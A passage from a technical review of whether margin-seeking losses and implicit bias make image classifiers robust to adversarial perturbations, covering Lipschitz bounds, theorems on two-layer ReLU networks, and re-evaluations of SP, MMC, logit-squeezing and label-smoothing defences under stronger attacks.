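which is the half-distance bound for the closest pair. The boundary is then a maximum-margin boundary in input space. A score with these properties always exists, for example

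f(x) = min over i of (t_i + K‖x − x_i‖)

where t_i is the target of sample x_i, either m or −m. Reaching the optimum with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant would therefore be enough to prove what Gao and colleagues want for the training set. In the example with φ, K is 14.4, ten times the smallest possible value, and the guaranteed margin is a tenth of the best one.

A large logit gap does not ensure robustness if the network's Lipschitz constant is also large. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) makes this point and adds a term to the training loss that rewards a large ratio of gap to constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, illustrate it with one CIFAR-10 image and two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2 between its top two logits, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about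 0.07 was enough to close it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a gap that works out to only 0.34 on the same image, yet its prediction was guaranteed not to change within an L2 distance of about 0.24.

In practice, it is hard to find a useful L. For a network without attention layers, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of each layer gives an upper bound, but it is often far too high. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 100. To get a tighter bound, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson build networks largely from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and have scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite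 Lipschitz constant.

The estimate of L must also not be too low. Brau and colleagues warn that a common method of computing a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the guaranteed distance too large.

Feature margins may still be informative in networks with no useful bound. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) used an attack to estimate the input margins of 10,000 test images and compared them with the logit gaps. In most of the adversarially trained networks they examined, images with larger logit gaps tended to have larger input margins, with correlations of up to 0.86. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 were exceptions. They point out that a Lipschitz bound alone does not ensure this agreement, because an image far from the boundary can still have a small logit gap. The networks' training included attacked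 inputs, so the results do not show that feature margins reliably indicate input margins in networks trained only with an SP loss.

### What Gao and colleagues did prove

Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 are best read as results about the last layer. If a two-class network reaches the SP optimum on every training sample, all the samples are the same distance from the boundary in feature space, m/‖w‖, where w is the weight vector of the score. Cross-entropy has no comparable result at finite weights because it has no minimum there. The midpoint result also holds with more than two classes if all the wrong classes have equal logits. For a linear score and samples at −1 and 1, the optimum also places the boundary at the midpoint of the inputs.

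Together with a Lipschitz bound K, the two-class result gives every training sample the same guaranteed input margin, m/K. In a two-class problem using SP cross-entropy with η = 1, K would have to be at most 2.9 for this margin to cover the usual L2 perturbation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The SP loss fixes m but does not limit K. Gao and colleagues say the midpoint result applies "in a most simple scenario" and leave a theory of general learning problems to future work. This limited claim describes their proofs more accurately than the word "guaranteed".

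## Does a large margin in a deep network's weights mean a large margin at its inputs?

Training might supply the missing limit on the Lipschitz constant. A network with small weights can't change its scores very fast as the input changes, so if gradient descent favours weights that are small relative to the scores they produce, it may also favour large input margins. This tendency leads to the maximum-margin boundary in linear classifiers, but the corresponding theorem for deeper networks is about the parameter-space margin. A network can have a large parameter-space margin and still have very small input margins.

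### What gradient flow maximises

Lyu and Li study homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the score by c^L for some fixed L. They make two further assumptions:

- The loss has an exponential tail, as the exponential loss, the logistic loss and cross-entropy do.
- At some point the training loss falls low enough to guarantee that every training sample is on the correct side.

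From then on, gradient flow drives the loss to zero and the weights θ grow without limit. Their direction, θ/‖θ‖, approaches the directions of stationary points of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² over θ, subject to y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every sample i

This is the SVM problem with the network's score f in place of w·x + b. Any weights that classify all the samples correctly can be rescaled so that the smallest score gap is exactly 1. Weights with a larger parameter-space margin are smaller after this rescaling, so solving the problem maximises that margin.

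The proof tracks log(1/𝓛)/‖θ‖^L, where 𝓛 is the exponential loss summed over N samples. The numerator is below the smallest score gap by at most log N, so the expression is a smoothed version of the parameter-space margin. Lyu and Li prove that this expression never decreases once 𝓛 is below 1.

A stationary point satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the rule "set the derivative to zero" to problems with constraints. Here they require θ to be a linear combination of the gradients of the samples' score gaps with respect to the weights. The coefficients can't be negative, and only samples with a gap of exactly 1 can have positive coefficients.

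For a linear classifier the problem is convex, so a stationary point is the best solution, but for a deeper network it may not be. Suppose the score is u²x₁ + v²x₂ and the only training sample is (1, 2), with a positive label. The weights u = 1, v = 0 and the weights u = 0, v = 0.71 both give a score of 1 and satisfy the KKT conditions, but the first pair has a parameter-space margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 2. The gradient with respect to v is proportional to v, so training that starts at v = 0 stays there and never reaches the better solution. A ReLU neuron that is inactive for every training sample is stuck in the same way.

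The theorem applies to ReLU networks only when they are trained by gradient flow. For ordinary gradient descent, Lyu and Li assume a network that is twice differentiable in its weights, which rules out ReLU.

### The argument for longer training

Lyu and Li suggest that longer training may make a network more robust, because the parameter-space margin tends to increase during training. For fully connected ReLU networks, this margin is a lower bound on the L2 input margin of a training sample. For other networks, it must first be divided by a Lipschitz constant to give such a bound.

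Their experiments support the suggestion. A convolutional network trained on MNIST with a constant step size had a parameter-space margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. They also report noticeably better L2 robustness on both training and test images.

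However, raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. The experiments show that robustness improved during those training runs, but not how close it came to the best a network could achieve on the same data.

### Three networks that fit the same samples

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir found a setting in which the margin at the inputs stays far below the best possible. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* explains the idea with samples that are all at right angles to one another. Suppose the dimension d is 10,000 and there are 10,000 samples, half positive and half negative, each with a value of 100 on its own coordinate and zero on all the others. Any two samples are about 141 apart, so by the half-distance bound no classifier can give all of them a margin above 70.7.

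Each of the following ReLU networks gives every positive sample a score of 1 and every negative sample a score of −1. The paper compares the first two, and the third merges the neurons of the second:

- The capped network has one neuron per sample, with output [x_i/50 − 1]₊, which it adds for positive samples and subtracts for negative ones.
- The uncapped network also has one neuron per sample, but without a bias, so the output is [x_i/100]₊.
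- The averaging network has only two neurons. One adds up the 5,000 coordinates of the positive samples and divides by 100, the other does the same for the negative samples, and the score is the difference between their outputs.

Each sample lies at the end of its own axis. In the capped network, a neuron responds only beyond the halfway point of its axis, so its active region is a cap around one sample. Each sample is at a distance of 50 from the boundary of every cap, including its own. A perturbation shorter than 50 therefore can't move it out of its own cap or into another, so the sign of the score can't change.

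Without the biases, every cap extends back to the origin. A positive sample has zeros on all the other coordinates, so it now lies on the edge of all 5,000 negative regions. Raising each negative coordinate by 0.02 makes all those neurons respond a little, and together they cancel the score of 1. This perturbation has length only 1.41. In the averaging network, an attacker can also lower all the positive coordinates, so a perturbation of length 1 is enough.

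| Network | ‖θ‖² | Parameter-space margin | Distance from each sample to a zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 20,004 | 0.00005 | 50 |
| Uncapped | 200 | 0.005 | 1.41 |
| Averaging | 2.83 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

(Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The table uses the multipliers that make ‖θ‖ smallest.)

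The parameter-space margin is a valid lower bound on the distance in all three rows, but it ranks the networks in the wrong order. The capped network needs large biases to keep each neuron inactive for the other samples, and these biases count towards ‖θ‖. Sharing one neuron among 5,000 samples greatly reduces ‖θ‖, but it lets an attacker use 5,000 directions at once.

In input space, the averaging network's boundary passes through the midpoint of every pair of opposite samples. But it is tilted by 89.2° from each pair's perpendicular bisector, so its margin is 1 instead of 70.7. The SVM's margin is also 1, so no flat boundary can do better on these samples, and a robust boundary has to bend around them individually.

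Without biases, the uncapped and averaging networks both satisfy the KKT conditions, although one has a parameter-space margin about 70 times larger than the other. Both are fragile, so finding the global optimum instead of a poorer stationary point would not fix the fragility here.

### Every stationary point can be fragile

Vardi and colleagues prove that this is not a peculiarity of three hand-built networks. Their theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks of any width and m training samples of length √d. Each class must make up at least a fixed fraction of the samples, and the samples must be nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two different samples, the limit is

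m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

Every KKT point of the margin problem then has a single small perturbation z that reverses the sign of the score on every training sample when subtracted from positive samples or added to negative ones. The length of z is at most of order √(d/m). With exactly orthogonal samples, m can be as large as a third of d, in which case the length of z stays bounded as d grows. A capped network for the same data has margins of order √d.

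The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of all the training samples, each multiplied by its label. The proof works as follows for a positive sample:

1. By the KKT conditions, the incoming weights of each neuron are a weighted sum of training samples. A neuron that raises the score has positive coefficients for positive samples and negative coefficients for negative ones. For a neuron that lowers the score, the signs are reversed.
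2. The samples are nearly orthogonal, so subtracting z lowers the input of every neuron that raises the score and increases the input of every neuron that lowers it.
3. Some of the neurons that lower the score may be inactive at first. The KKT conditions limit how far below their thresholds they can be, so a short move is enough to reach the thresholds.
4. Any further move in the same direction lowers the score, and z is long enough to take it from 1 to −1.

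Since z depends only on the data, the same perturbation works on every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow can converge to. This matches the observation that an adversarial perturbation for one network often works on another.

The limit on m allows only about √d random samples, up to a logarithmic factor, and z then has a length of about d^(1/4). Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on larger random datasets, with up to d^1.5 samples in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still reversed the labels of all the samples at or near the smallest score gap, which made up at least 92% of each dataset. In separate runs with d samples, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

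The labels in these experiments were random, so there was no pattern for the network to learn. The fragility might therefore be due to memorisation.

### Clusters: accurate on new inputs but still fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, rule out that explanation. Their data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. Each sample is its cluster's centre plus normally distributed noise, and all samples in a cluster share a label. With at least k(ln d)² training samples, every KKT point of the margin problem classifies new inputs accurately with high probability, however wide the two-layer ReLU network is. The same implicit bias, training's tendency to pick one solution among many that fit the data, also makes the network fragile. If each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) reverses the label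 of almost any new input. But a capped network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

With about √d clusters, the two sizes grow like d^(1/4) and √d. If the number of clusters is fixed, both grow like √d, so the theorem shows no growing gap. The loss of robustness comes from dividing each class into many separate clusters.

Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and the trained network are both accurate on new inputs, but only the network fails under perturbations much shorter than √d. A robust classifier therefore exists for these data, and a simple learning rule finds one.

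The theorem applies in very high dimensions. Its conditions jointly limit the number of clusters, the noise and the overlap between centres. If the centres are exactly orthogonal and there are 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the conditions allow at most nine clusters when the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.018, and none when the standard deviation is 1.

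Another gap is that KKT points describe the end of infinitely long training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps, assuming exactly orthogonal cluster centres, small starting weights and a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. After a number of steps of order one over the step size, each neuron's incoming weights are close to a multiple of the sum of all the cluster centres in one class. This averaging network is almost perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, but its robust accuracy is almost zero at perturbations of order √(d/k).

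The proof requires the dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters, so ten clusters would need a dimension on the order of ten billion. But the behaviour also appeared in a simulation with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, where the neurons lined up almost equally with all five centres of their class.

Li and colleagues also show that more detailed labels can prevent averaging. If the network learns to predict the cluster instead of the class, each neuron lines up with one cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities for each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d, the largest possible up to a constant factor. Detailed labels don't guarantee robustness, because another network also has almost no loss on the cluster labels but is fragile. The implicit bias of gradient descent helps here because it leads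 to the robust network.

In a test on real images, the ten CIFAR-10 classes were merged into two groups of five, and the MNIST digits into odd and even. ResNet-18 networks trained on all ten labels withstood L2 PGD attacks on the merged task better than networks trained on only two. But ten labels still allow plenty of averaging within each class, and PGD still defeats ordinarily trained ten-class CIFAR-10 networks on almost every image.

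### Data in a low-dimensional subspace

Averaging makes a network sensitive along directions in which the samples lie. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that training can also leave a network sensitive along directions in which the samples don't vary. The proof assumes that all the data lie in a linear subspace, with ℓ of the d dimensions perpendicular to it, but the samples can be arranged in any way inside it.

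The first-layer gradient for each sample is a multiple of that sample. Gradient descent therefore leaves the part of a neuron's weights that is perpendicular to the subspace at its random starting value, like the unused last-layer weight in the earlier tilt example.

With standard starting weights, m neurons and a of them active at an input x in the subspace, the gradient of the score perpendicular to the subspace is, with high probability, at least

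√(aℓ / (2md))

A second theorem proves that an actual perturbation exists. If b active neurons push the score towards the other class, the label changes after a perpendicular move of length at most

8√2 · |score at x| · (m/b) · √(d/ℓ)

When both fractions are constant and the number of training steps is polynomial in d, scores near the margin grow only as a power of log d. The perturbation then becomes very short compared with a typical input, whose length is about √d.

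These results apply to every input in the subspace, not just to training samples. How much they explain about real images is less clear. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal directions contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in that subspace and half the neurons were active, the perpendicular gradient would be at least 0.48. But the theorem on perturbations also requires

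ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d)

which here allows at most eight neurons. If two of the eight are active and push towards the other class, the guaranteed perturbation is 47 times the score, which is hardly small when √d is 55. Real images also vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training does adjust those weights a little.

Unlike averaging, which comes from the margin problem, this weakness comes from the starting weights, so longer training with cross-entropy should slowly reduce it, as in the tilt example. Melamed and colleagues prove that smaller starting weights or a strong enough L2 weight penalty also make the network more robust in these directions. Their experiments suggest that the same may be true of deeper networks.

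### A different activation can reverse the result

Averaging is a property of ReLU as well as of gradient descent. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the clustered data but replace ReLU with a polynomial version, called pReLU. The score becomes

f(x) = Σ_j v_j [w_j·x]₊^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1)

With p = 1, this is an ordinary two-layer ReLU network. With a larger p and an input x of length 1, each active neuron's ReLU output is multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w_j, so the neuron responds much less to inputs that are poorly aligned with w_j.

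This changes what a neuron learns early in training, when the weights are small and mainly their directions matter. Suppose one class has four orthogonal cluster centres of length 1. A neuron pointing at their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each, and a neuron pointing at one centre has a cosine of 1 with that centre and 0 with the rest. Gradient flow turns the neuron towards directions where the sum of the p-th powers of the cosines is large:

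| p | Pointing at the average | Pointing at one centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |

With ReLU, the average of the centres is a better direction for a neuron than any single centre. When p is above 2, a single centre is better, and each neuron tends towards the centre closest to its starting direction.

For K clusters with centres of length 1, Min and Vidal calculate how large a perturbation each kind of classifier can withstand in high dimensions. The limit is about 1/√K for the averaging network and about √2/2, or 0.71, for a pReLU network with one neuron per centre. The pReLU limit is half the distance between centres, which are √2 apart. The averaging network also reaches 0.71 when each class has one cluster (K = 2), but its limit falls to 0.22 with 20 clusters and 0.07 with 200.

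These calculations were for networks with chosen weights, and in 2024 it was still a conjecture that training would find such weights. *Feature Averaging* largely settled the ReLU half of the conjecture, for a network with fixed output weights. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, then proved the pReLU half for p > 2. When the clusters are tight enough, gradient flow reaches a network that is robust to attacks of size up to almost 0.71, without adversarial training. They also prove that, for every classifier, an attack of size 0.71 succeeds on a fraction of inputs at least as large as the smaller class's share, so no classifier can be much more robust than this.

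The proof uses squared loss, which has a finite optimum, but that doesn't explain the robustness. In their account of ReLU networks trained on orthogonal data, the neurons line up with class averages, whereas pReLU neurons line up with single centres.

The guarantee also requires the weights to start small and each neuron to start out pointing either clearly closer to one centre than to the others or away from all of them. Random starting weights fail this condition in high dimensions because they are almost equally far from every centre. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training from random weights still found the robust classifier. With 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with p = 3 was nearly optimal, while an ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and logistic regression were not. The 2024 paper also reports that shallow pReLU networks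 were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets.

### Which data and architectures fall on each side

| Data | Network and training | Input margin compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per class, in one dimension | Two ReLU neurons | Equal in the limit, but approached very slowly |
| Many nearly orthogonal samples or clusters per class | Two-layer ReLU, class labels | Much smaller |
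| Many orthogonal clusters per class | Two-layer ReLU, cluster labels | Within a constant factor |
| Many orthogonal clusters per class | Two-layer pReLU with p > 2 | Almost equal |
| Low-dimensional subspace | Two-layer ReLU, standard starting weights | Can be much smaller, because of directions outside the subspace |
| Low-dimensional subspace | The same, with smaller starting weights or an L2 penalty | Improved in those directions |

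A large parameter-space margin is therefore the most reliable sign of a large input margin when each class forms a single compact group and the weights have no leftover components outside the span of the data. Photographs of one class probably vary too much to form such a group, but they don't form a set of orthogonal clusters either. All the theorems in the table concern two-layer networks. Lyu and Li's theorem also covers deeper homogeneous networks, where gradient flow still approaches stationary points of the margin problem, but it doesn't establish whether those points are robust.

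Changing the optimiser may speed up convergence but won't necessarily produce a more robust network. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite two methods for linear classifiers that close the gap to the maximum margin much faster than gradient descent. One scales its steps by the training loss and closes the gap at a rate of 1/t, and the other repeatedly rescales the weights and closes it exponentially fast. They caution that neither method necessarily has the same implicit bias in a nonlinear network. If it did, it would reach the averaging network sooner on clustered data, which would not improve robustness.

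Smorodinsky and colleagues note that Adam's implicit bias may differ from that of gradient flow, so guarantees for one may not hold for the other. The negative results may not hold for Adam either. The subspace theorem, for example, depends on updates that never leave the subspace containing the data. Adam scales each coordinate separately, so its updates can leave that subspace unless the subspace lines up with the coordinate axes. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace may then grow or shrink.

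## Do networks trained with midpoint-seeking losses withstand strong attacks?

A boundary halfway between features can still run close to an image, and small weights don't prevent this, so experiments are needed to show whether midpoint-seeking losses help in practice. The published gains are large, but they were measured against weak attacks. Networks trained with the losses most similar to SP loss lost almost all their apparent robustness when other researchers used stronger attacks.

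### The attack tests on SP loss

Gao and colleagues trained four standard image networks with cross-entropy and with SP focal loss, using no adversarial examples in training. They saved the most accurate version of each network and attacked it in four ways:

- FGSM with ε = 0.007, which is less than two brightness levels
- the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started from the unaltered image, with ε = 8/255
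- PGD with ε = 8/255
- UPGD, another variant of PGD, with ε = 4/255.

The iterative attacks took 40 steps of 1/255. The results for three of the networks on CIFAR-10, as percentages, were:

| Network and loss | Clean test images | FGSM | BIM | PGD | UPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cross-entropy | 76.18 | 70.52 | 12.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18, SP focal | 76.06 | 90.56 | 71.19 | 50.96 | 43.28 |
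| GoogLeNet, cross-entropy | 80.01 | 64.82 | 10.83 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
| GoogLeNet, SP focal | 78.72 | 74.27 | 44.05 | 23.66 | 17.45 |
| DenseNet-121, cross-entropy | 77.24 | 50.37 | 4.06 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| DenseNet-121, SP focal | 79.46 | 82.22 | 54.92 | 33.76 | 23.07 |

SP focal loss raised accuracy under every attack, with little change in clean accuracy. The gains were much smaller on harder datasets. These are the ResNet-18 results on the other image collections:

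| Dataset | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, SP focal | UPGD, cross-entropy | UPGD, SP focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.81 | 77.54 | 24.11 | 63.59 |
| CINIC-10 (PGD at 1/255) | 9.00 | 16.10 | 8.50 | 10.02 |
| Clothing-1M | 0 | 5.40 | 0 | 0.014 |
| VOC2007 | 1.30 | 3.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Clothing-1M contains photographs of clothes in 14 classes, and VOC2007 contains photographs with more complicated backgrounds. Gao and colleagues say that SP focal loss works better on datasets with fewer classes and on networks that generalise well.

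### Were these training images?

The SP-trained ResNet-18 correctly classifies 76.06% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, but 90.56% of images attacked with FGSM. An attack shouldn't make a network more accurate. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they attacked training or test images. Training images are more likely, because the network classifies all of them correctly before the attack.

Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is not unique to SP loss, so it isn't evidence of gradient masking on its own. On Fashion-MNIST, the ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy scores 92.72% on clean test images and 93.55% under FGSM. The most extreme case is on CINIC-10, where the ResNet-18 trained with SP loss scores 14.09% on clean test images, barely better than guessing among ten classes, but 59.0% under BIM.

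The Clothing-1M results support the same conclusion. Some are as small as 0.002%, or one image in 50,000. Gao and colleagues used 50,000 clean-labelled images and a validation set of 14,000, in which one image would count for 0.007%.

If the 50.96% was measured on training images, it is much less impressive. On test images, it would beat the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network under 20-step PGD. The fairer comparison for training images is with Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had about 93% accuracy on training images under 10-step PGD but only 44% on test images.

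The tables probably contain copying errors too. The SP-trained GoogLeNet has the same training and test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, to two decimal places. The SP-trained ResNet-34 has the same pair of accuracies on Clothing-1M and VOC2007.

### The attacks missed many adversarial examples

Every perturbation of at most 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so if the attacks used the same images, the UPGD result is an upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255. This lowers the figure for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 50.96% to at most 43.28%, and the figure for Clothing-1M from 5.40% to at most 0.014%, or seven images in 50,000.

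Gao and colleagues also compared SP focal loss with four other losses on CIFAR-10, under PGD attacks of 10 and 50 steps. One was the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a replacement for cross-entropy.

| Attack | SP focal | MMC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255, 10 steps | 47.8 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
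| ε = 8/255, 50 steps | 39.7 | 24.8 | 3.6 |
| ε = 16/255, 10 steps | 46.7 | 25.2 | 2.9 |
| ε = 16/255, 50 steps | 26.7 | 17.5 | 2.6 |

Doubling ε to 16/255 lowers the SP network's accuracy by only about one percentage point with 10 steps, but by 13 points with 50 steps. The step size is a likely reason for the small drop with 10 steps. If it was 1/255, as in the main tests, ten steps can't move any colour value by more than 10/255, so an attack that starts from the image stays well below the 16/255 limit.

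Fifty steps may still be too few. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested an ensemble of networks with a published accuracy of 48% under attack. Larger steps reduced this to 26%, and 250 iterations to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding one that works differently reduced it to zero. They also warn that BIM and PGD are so similar that when one fails, the other probably will too. All four attacks on SP loss follow gradients, so none of them tests whether the gradients are misleading.

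The comparison with other losses is not like for like. All sixteen figures for the other losses are identical to results in Pang and colleagues' paper, although Gao and colleagues say they reimplemented the methods. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy on test images, and their attacks on the MMC network maximised the MMC loss itself. It's unclear whether the attacks on the SP network were equally well adapted to it.

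### How a flat loss can hide adversarial examples

Gao and colleagues don't say which loss their attacks maximised. This matters because the gradient of the SP loss is zero at the score training aims for.

Take the samples at −1 and 1 again, with the score 1.44x, which is optimal for SP cross-entropy with η = 1. The boundary is at 0, so an attack on the sample at 1 with ε = 1.5 ought to succeed. The outcome depends on the loss and the starting point:

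- FGSM and BIM on the SP loss start at the sample, where the gradient is zero, and never move.
- PGD on the SP loss starts at a random point between −0.5 and 2.5. If this point is to the left of 1, the attack crosses the boundary. If it is to the right, the loss rises with the score, so PGD moves away from the boundary and stops at 2.5.
- FGSM on cross-entropy crosses the boundary in one step, because the gradient of cross-entropy points towards the boundary everywhere.

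The loss is 0.90 at the sample, 0.98 at 2.5 and 1.68 at −0.5. An attack stuck at 2.5 would have to lower the loss before it could reach the much higher value on the other side. With one random start, PGD fails half the time, so an evaluator would report 50% robust accuracy when the true figure is zero. With ten starts, it fails about once in a thousand attempts.

In a real network, training images end up slightly above or below the optimal score. For an image slightly above it, FGSM on the SP loss takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction, because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

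If this happened in the tests on SP loss, starting from a random point should have helped the attacker, and it did. ResNet-18 trained with SP loss had 71.19% accuracy under BIM and 50.96% under PGD, which uses a random start. But the cross-entropy network's accuracy was also lower under PGD (0.14%) than under BIM (12.12%), so the comparison doesn't settle which loss the attacks used.

Tramèr and colleagues say that attacks typically start with cross-entropy. If Gao and colleagues used it, the flat point did not weaken their attack. For SP focal loss with η = 0.03, the optimal probability of the correct class is 0.77, so the softmax is far from saturated and cross-entropy has a useful gradient. The high accuracy under PGD would then need a different explanation, such as too few steps, a loss with many local maxima, or some real robustness.

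No one appears to have published an independent re-test of SP-trained networks. The experiments show that these networks resist some short gradient-based attacks much better than cross-entropy networks do. Their performance under stronger attacks can only be inferred from similar losses.

### Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The MMC loss tests feature-space centring more directly than SP loss does. Pang and colleagues fix a centre μ_y for each class before training, and then minimise

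½‖u(x) − μ_y‖²

The class centres all have the same length and are as far apart in angle as possible. The network predicts the class whose centre is nearest, so the boundary between two classes is central and has no tilt, as in the networks of Su and colleagues. The main experiments use ten classes and centres of length 10, so an image whose features reach its class centre has a feature margin of about 7.5.

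Pang and colleagues tested their network more thoroughly than Gao and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10 test images, 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy to 24.8%, and 100 or 200 steps gave the same result. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. Accuracy was 37% under the version of SPSA that used the most computation. They concluded that the robustness was reliable and not a product of gradient masking.

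Tramèr and colleagues then reduced the accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). They first found that the largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200, values that completely saturate a softmax. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and moved each image so that its features approached the centre of a wrong class, trying every class in turn.

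The two papers disagree about the original tests. Tramèr and colleagues say the tests maximised cross-entropy and included no adaptive attack. Pang and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on the MMC loss, including targeted ones that minimised the distance to another class's centre and left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. If that description is right, choosing a suitable loss was not enough, and trying every class as the target may have made much of the difference.

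In both cases, nearly every test image had an adversarial example within 8/255, even though training had aimed for a large feature margin and an exactly central boundary.

### Logit squeezing

Logit squeezing trains a network with cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of the logits. It closely resembles the logit penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues treat as a special case of SP loss.

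In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with this penalty and with random noise added to the images. They attacked 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three versions of PGD. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the first version took 40 small steps, the second took 200 large ones, and the third repeated the second from 10,000 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 16/255, the first took 10 steps, the second took 400 larger ones, and the third used 100 starting points.

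| Dataset and training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | Many random starts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the default attack but worse under the strongest one, so testing with weak attacks can even rank two defences in the wrong order. All the CIFAR-10 figures are low because ε is twice the usual limit.

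Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima where a gradient-based attack can get stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, did not reveal this problem on MNIST, where accuracy under the attack was 54.1%.

### Label smoothing needs noise

The case for label smoothing starts from Elsayed and colleagues' approximation of the input margin, which is the logit gap divided by the size of its gradient. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training shrinks both the gap and the gradient, but shrinks the gradient much more. They asked whether shrinking the logit gap directly, which takes much less computation, would have the same effect on the gradients.

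Networks trained on MNIST with midpoint-seeking losses but without noise did not withstand a strong attack. With label smoothing, at all three strengths tested, networks classified more than 99% of clean test images correctly but none under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3. Logit squeezing also left no accuracy under the attack, and its accuracy on clean test images was only 64%.

This is some of the clearest evidence against relying on a finite optimum alone. Label smoothing gives the two classes equal and opposite target scores, so the midpoint argument applies to it. The evidence also comes from successful attacks, whereas the good results for SP loss depend on failed ones. However, an ε of 0.3 is large, since half the smallest distance between MNIST classes is only 0.369. The result therefore doesn't show whether smoothing improved robustness to smaller perturbations.

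Adding random noise to the training images changed the result. Noise alone gave about 12% accuracy on MNIST under the same attack, but noise and label smoothing together gave up to 79% in training runs of the same length. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that noise extends the effect of the penalty to inputs that don't look like training images, such as adversarial examples. Walker and colleagues used noise for a similar purpose, to penalise a large Jacobian. Neither effect depends on the decision boundary being central.

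On CIFAR-10, a network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with noise and strong logit squeezing was 52.3% accurate under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. With 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 40.9%, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network under such attacks. Their network was still more accurate on clean images (90.5% compared with 87.3%) and much faster to train.

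The choice of attack loss also mattered. Switching from cross-entropy to a loss based directly on the logits reduced one label-smoothed network's accuracy under attack from 53.9% to 40.7%.

Shafahi and colleagues checked for gradient masking. An attack with no size limit reduced accuracy to zero, and the loss looked smooth around the eight images they examined. Mosbach and colleagues used smaller networks and different settings, so their results don't directly refute these findings, but they show that a few attack restarts can be far too few to test a network trained this way.

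### Planes and horses

Nar and colleagues tested differential training on a single task, telling planes from horses in CIFAR-10. They trained a four-layer convolutional network twice, once with cross-entropy and once with differential training's squared loss on pairs. Both versions classified every training image correctly. Test accuracy was 94.65% with differential training and 93.65% with cross-entropy.

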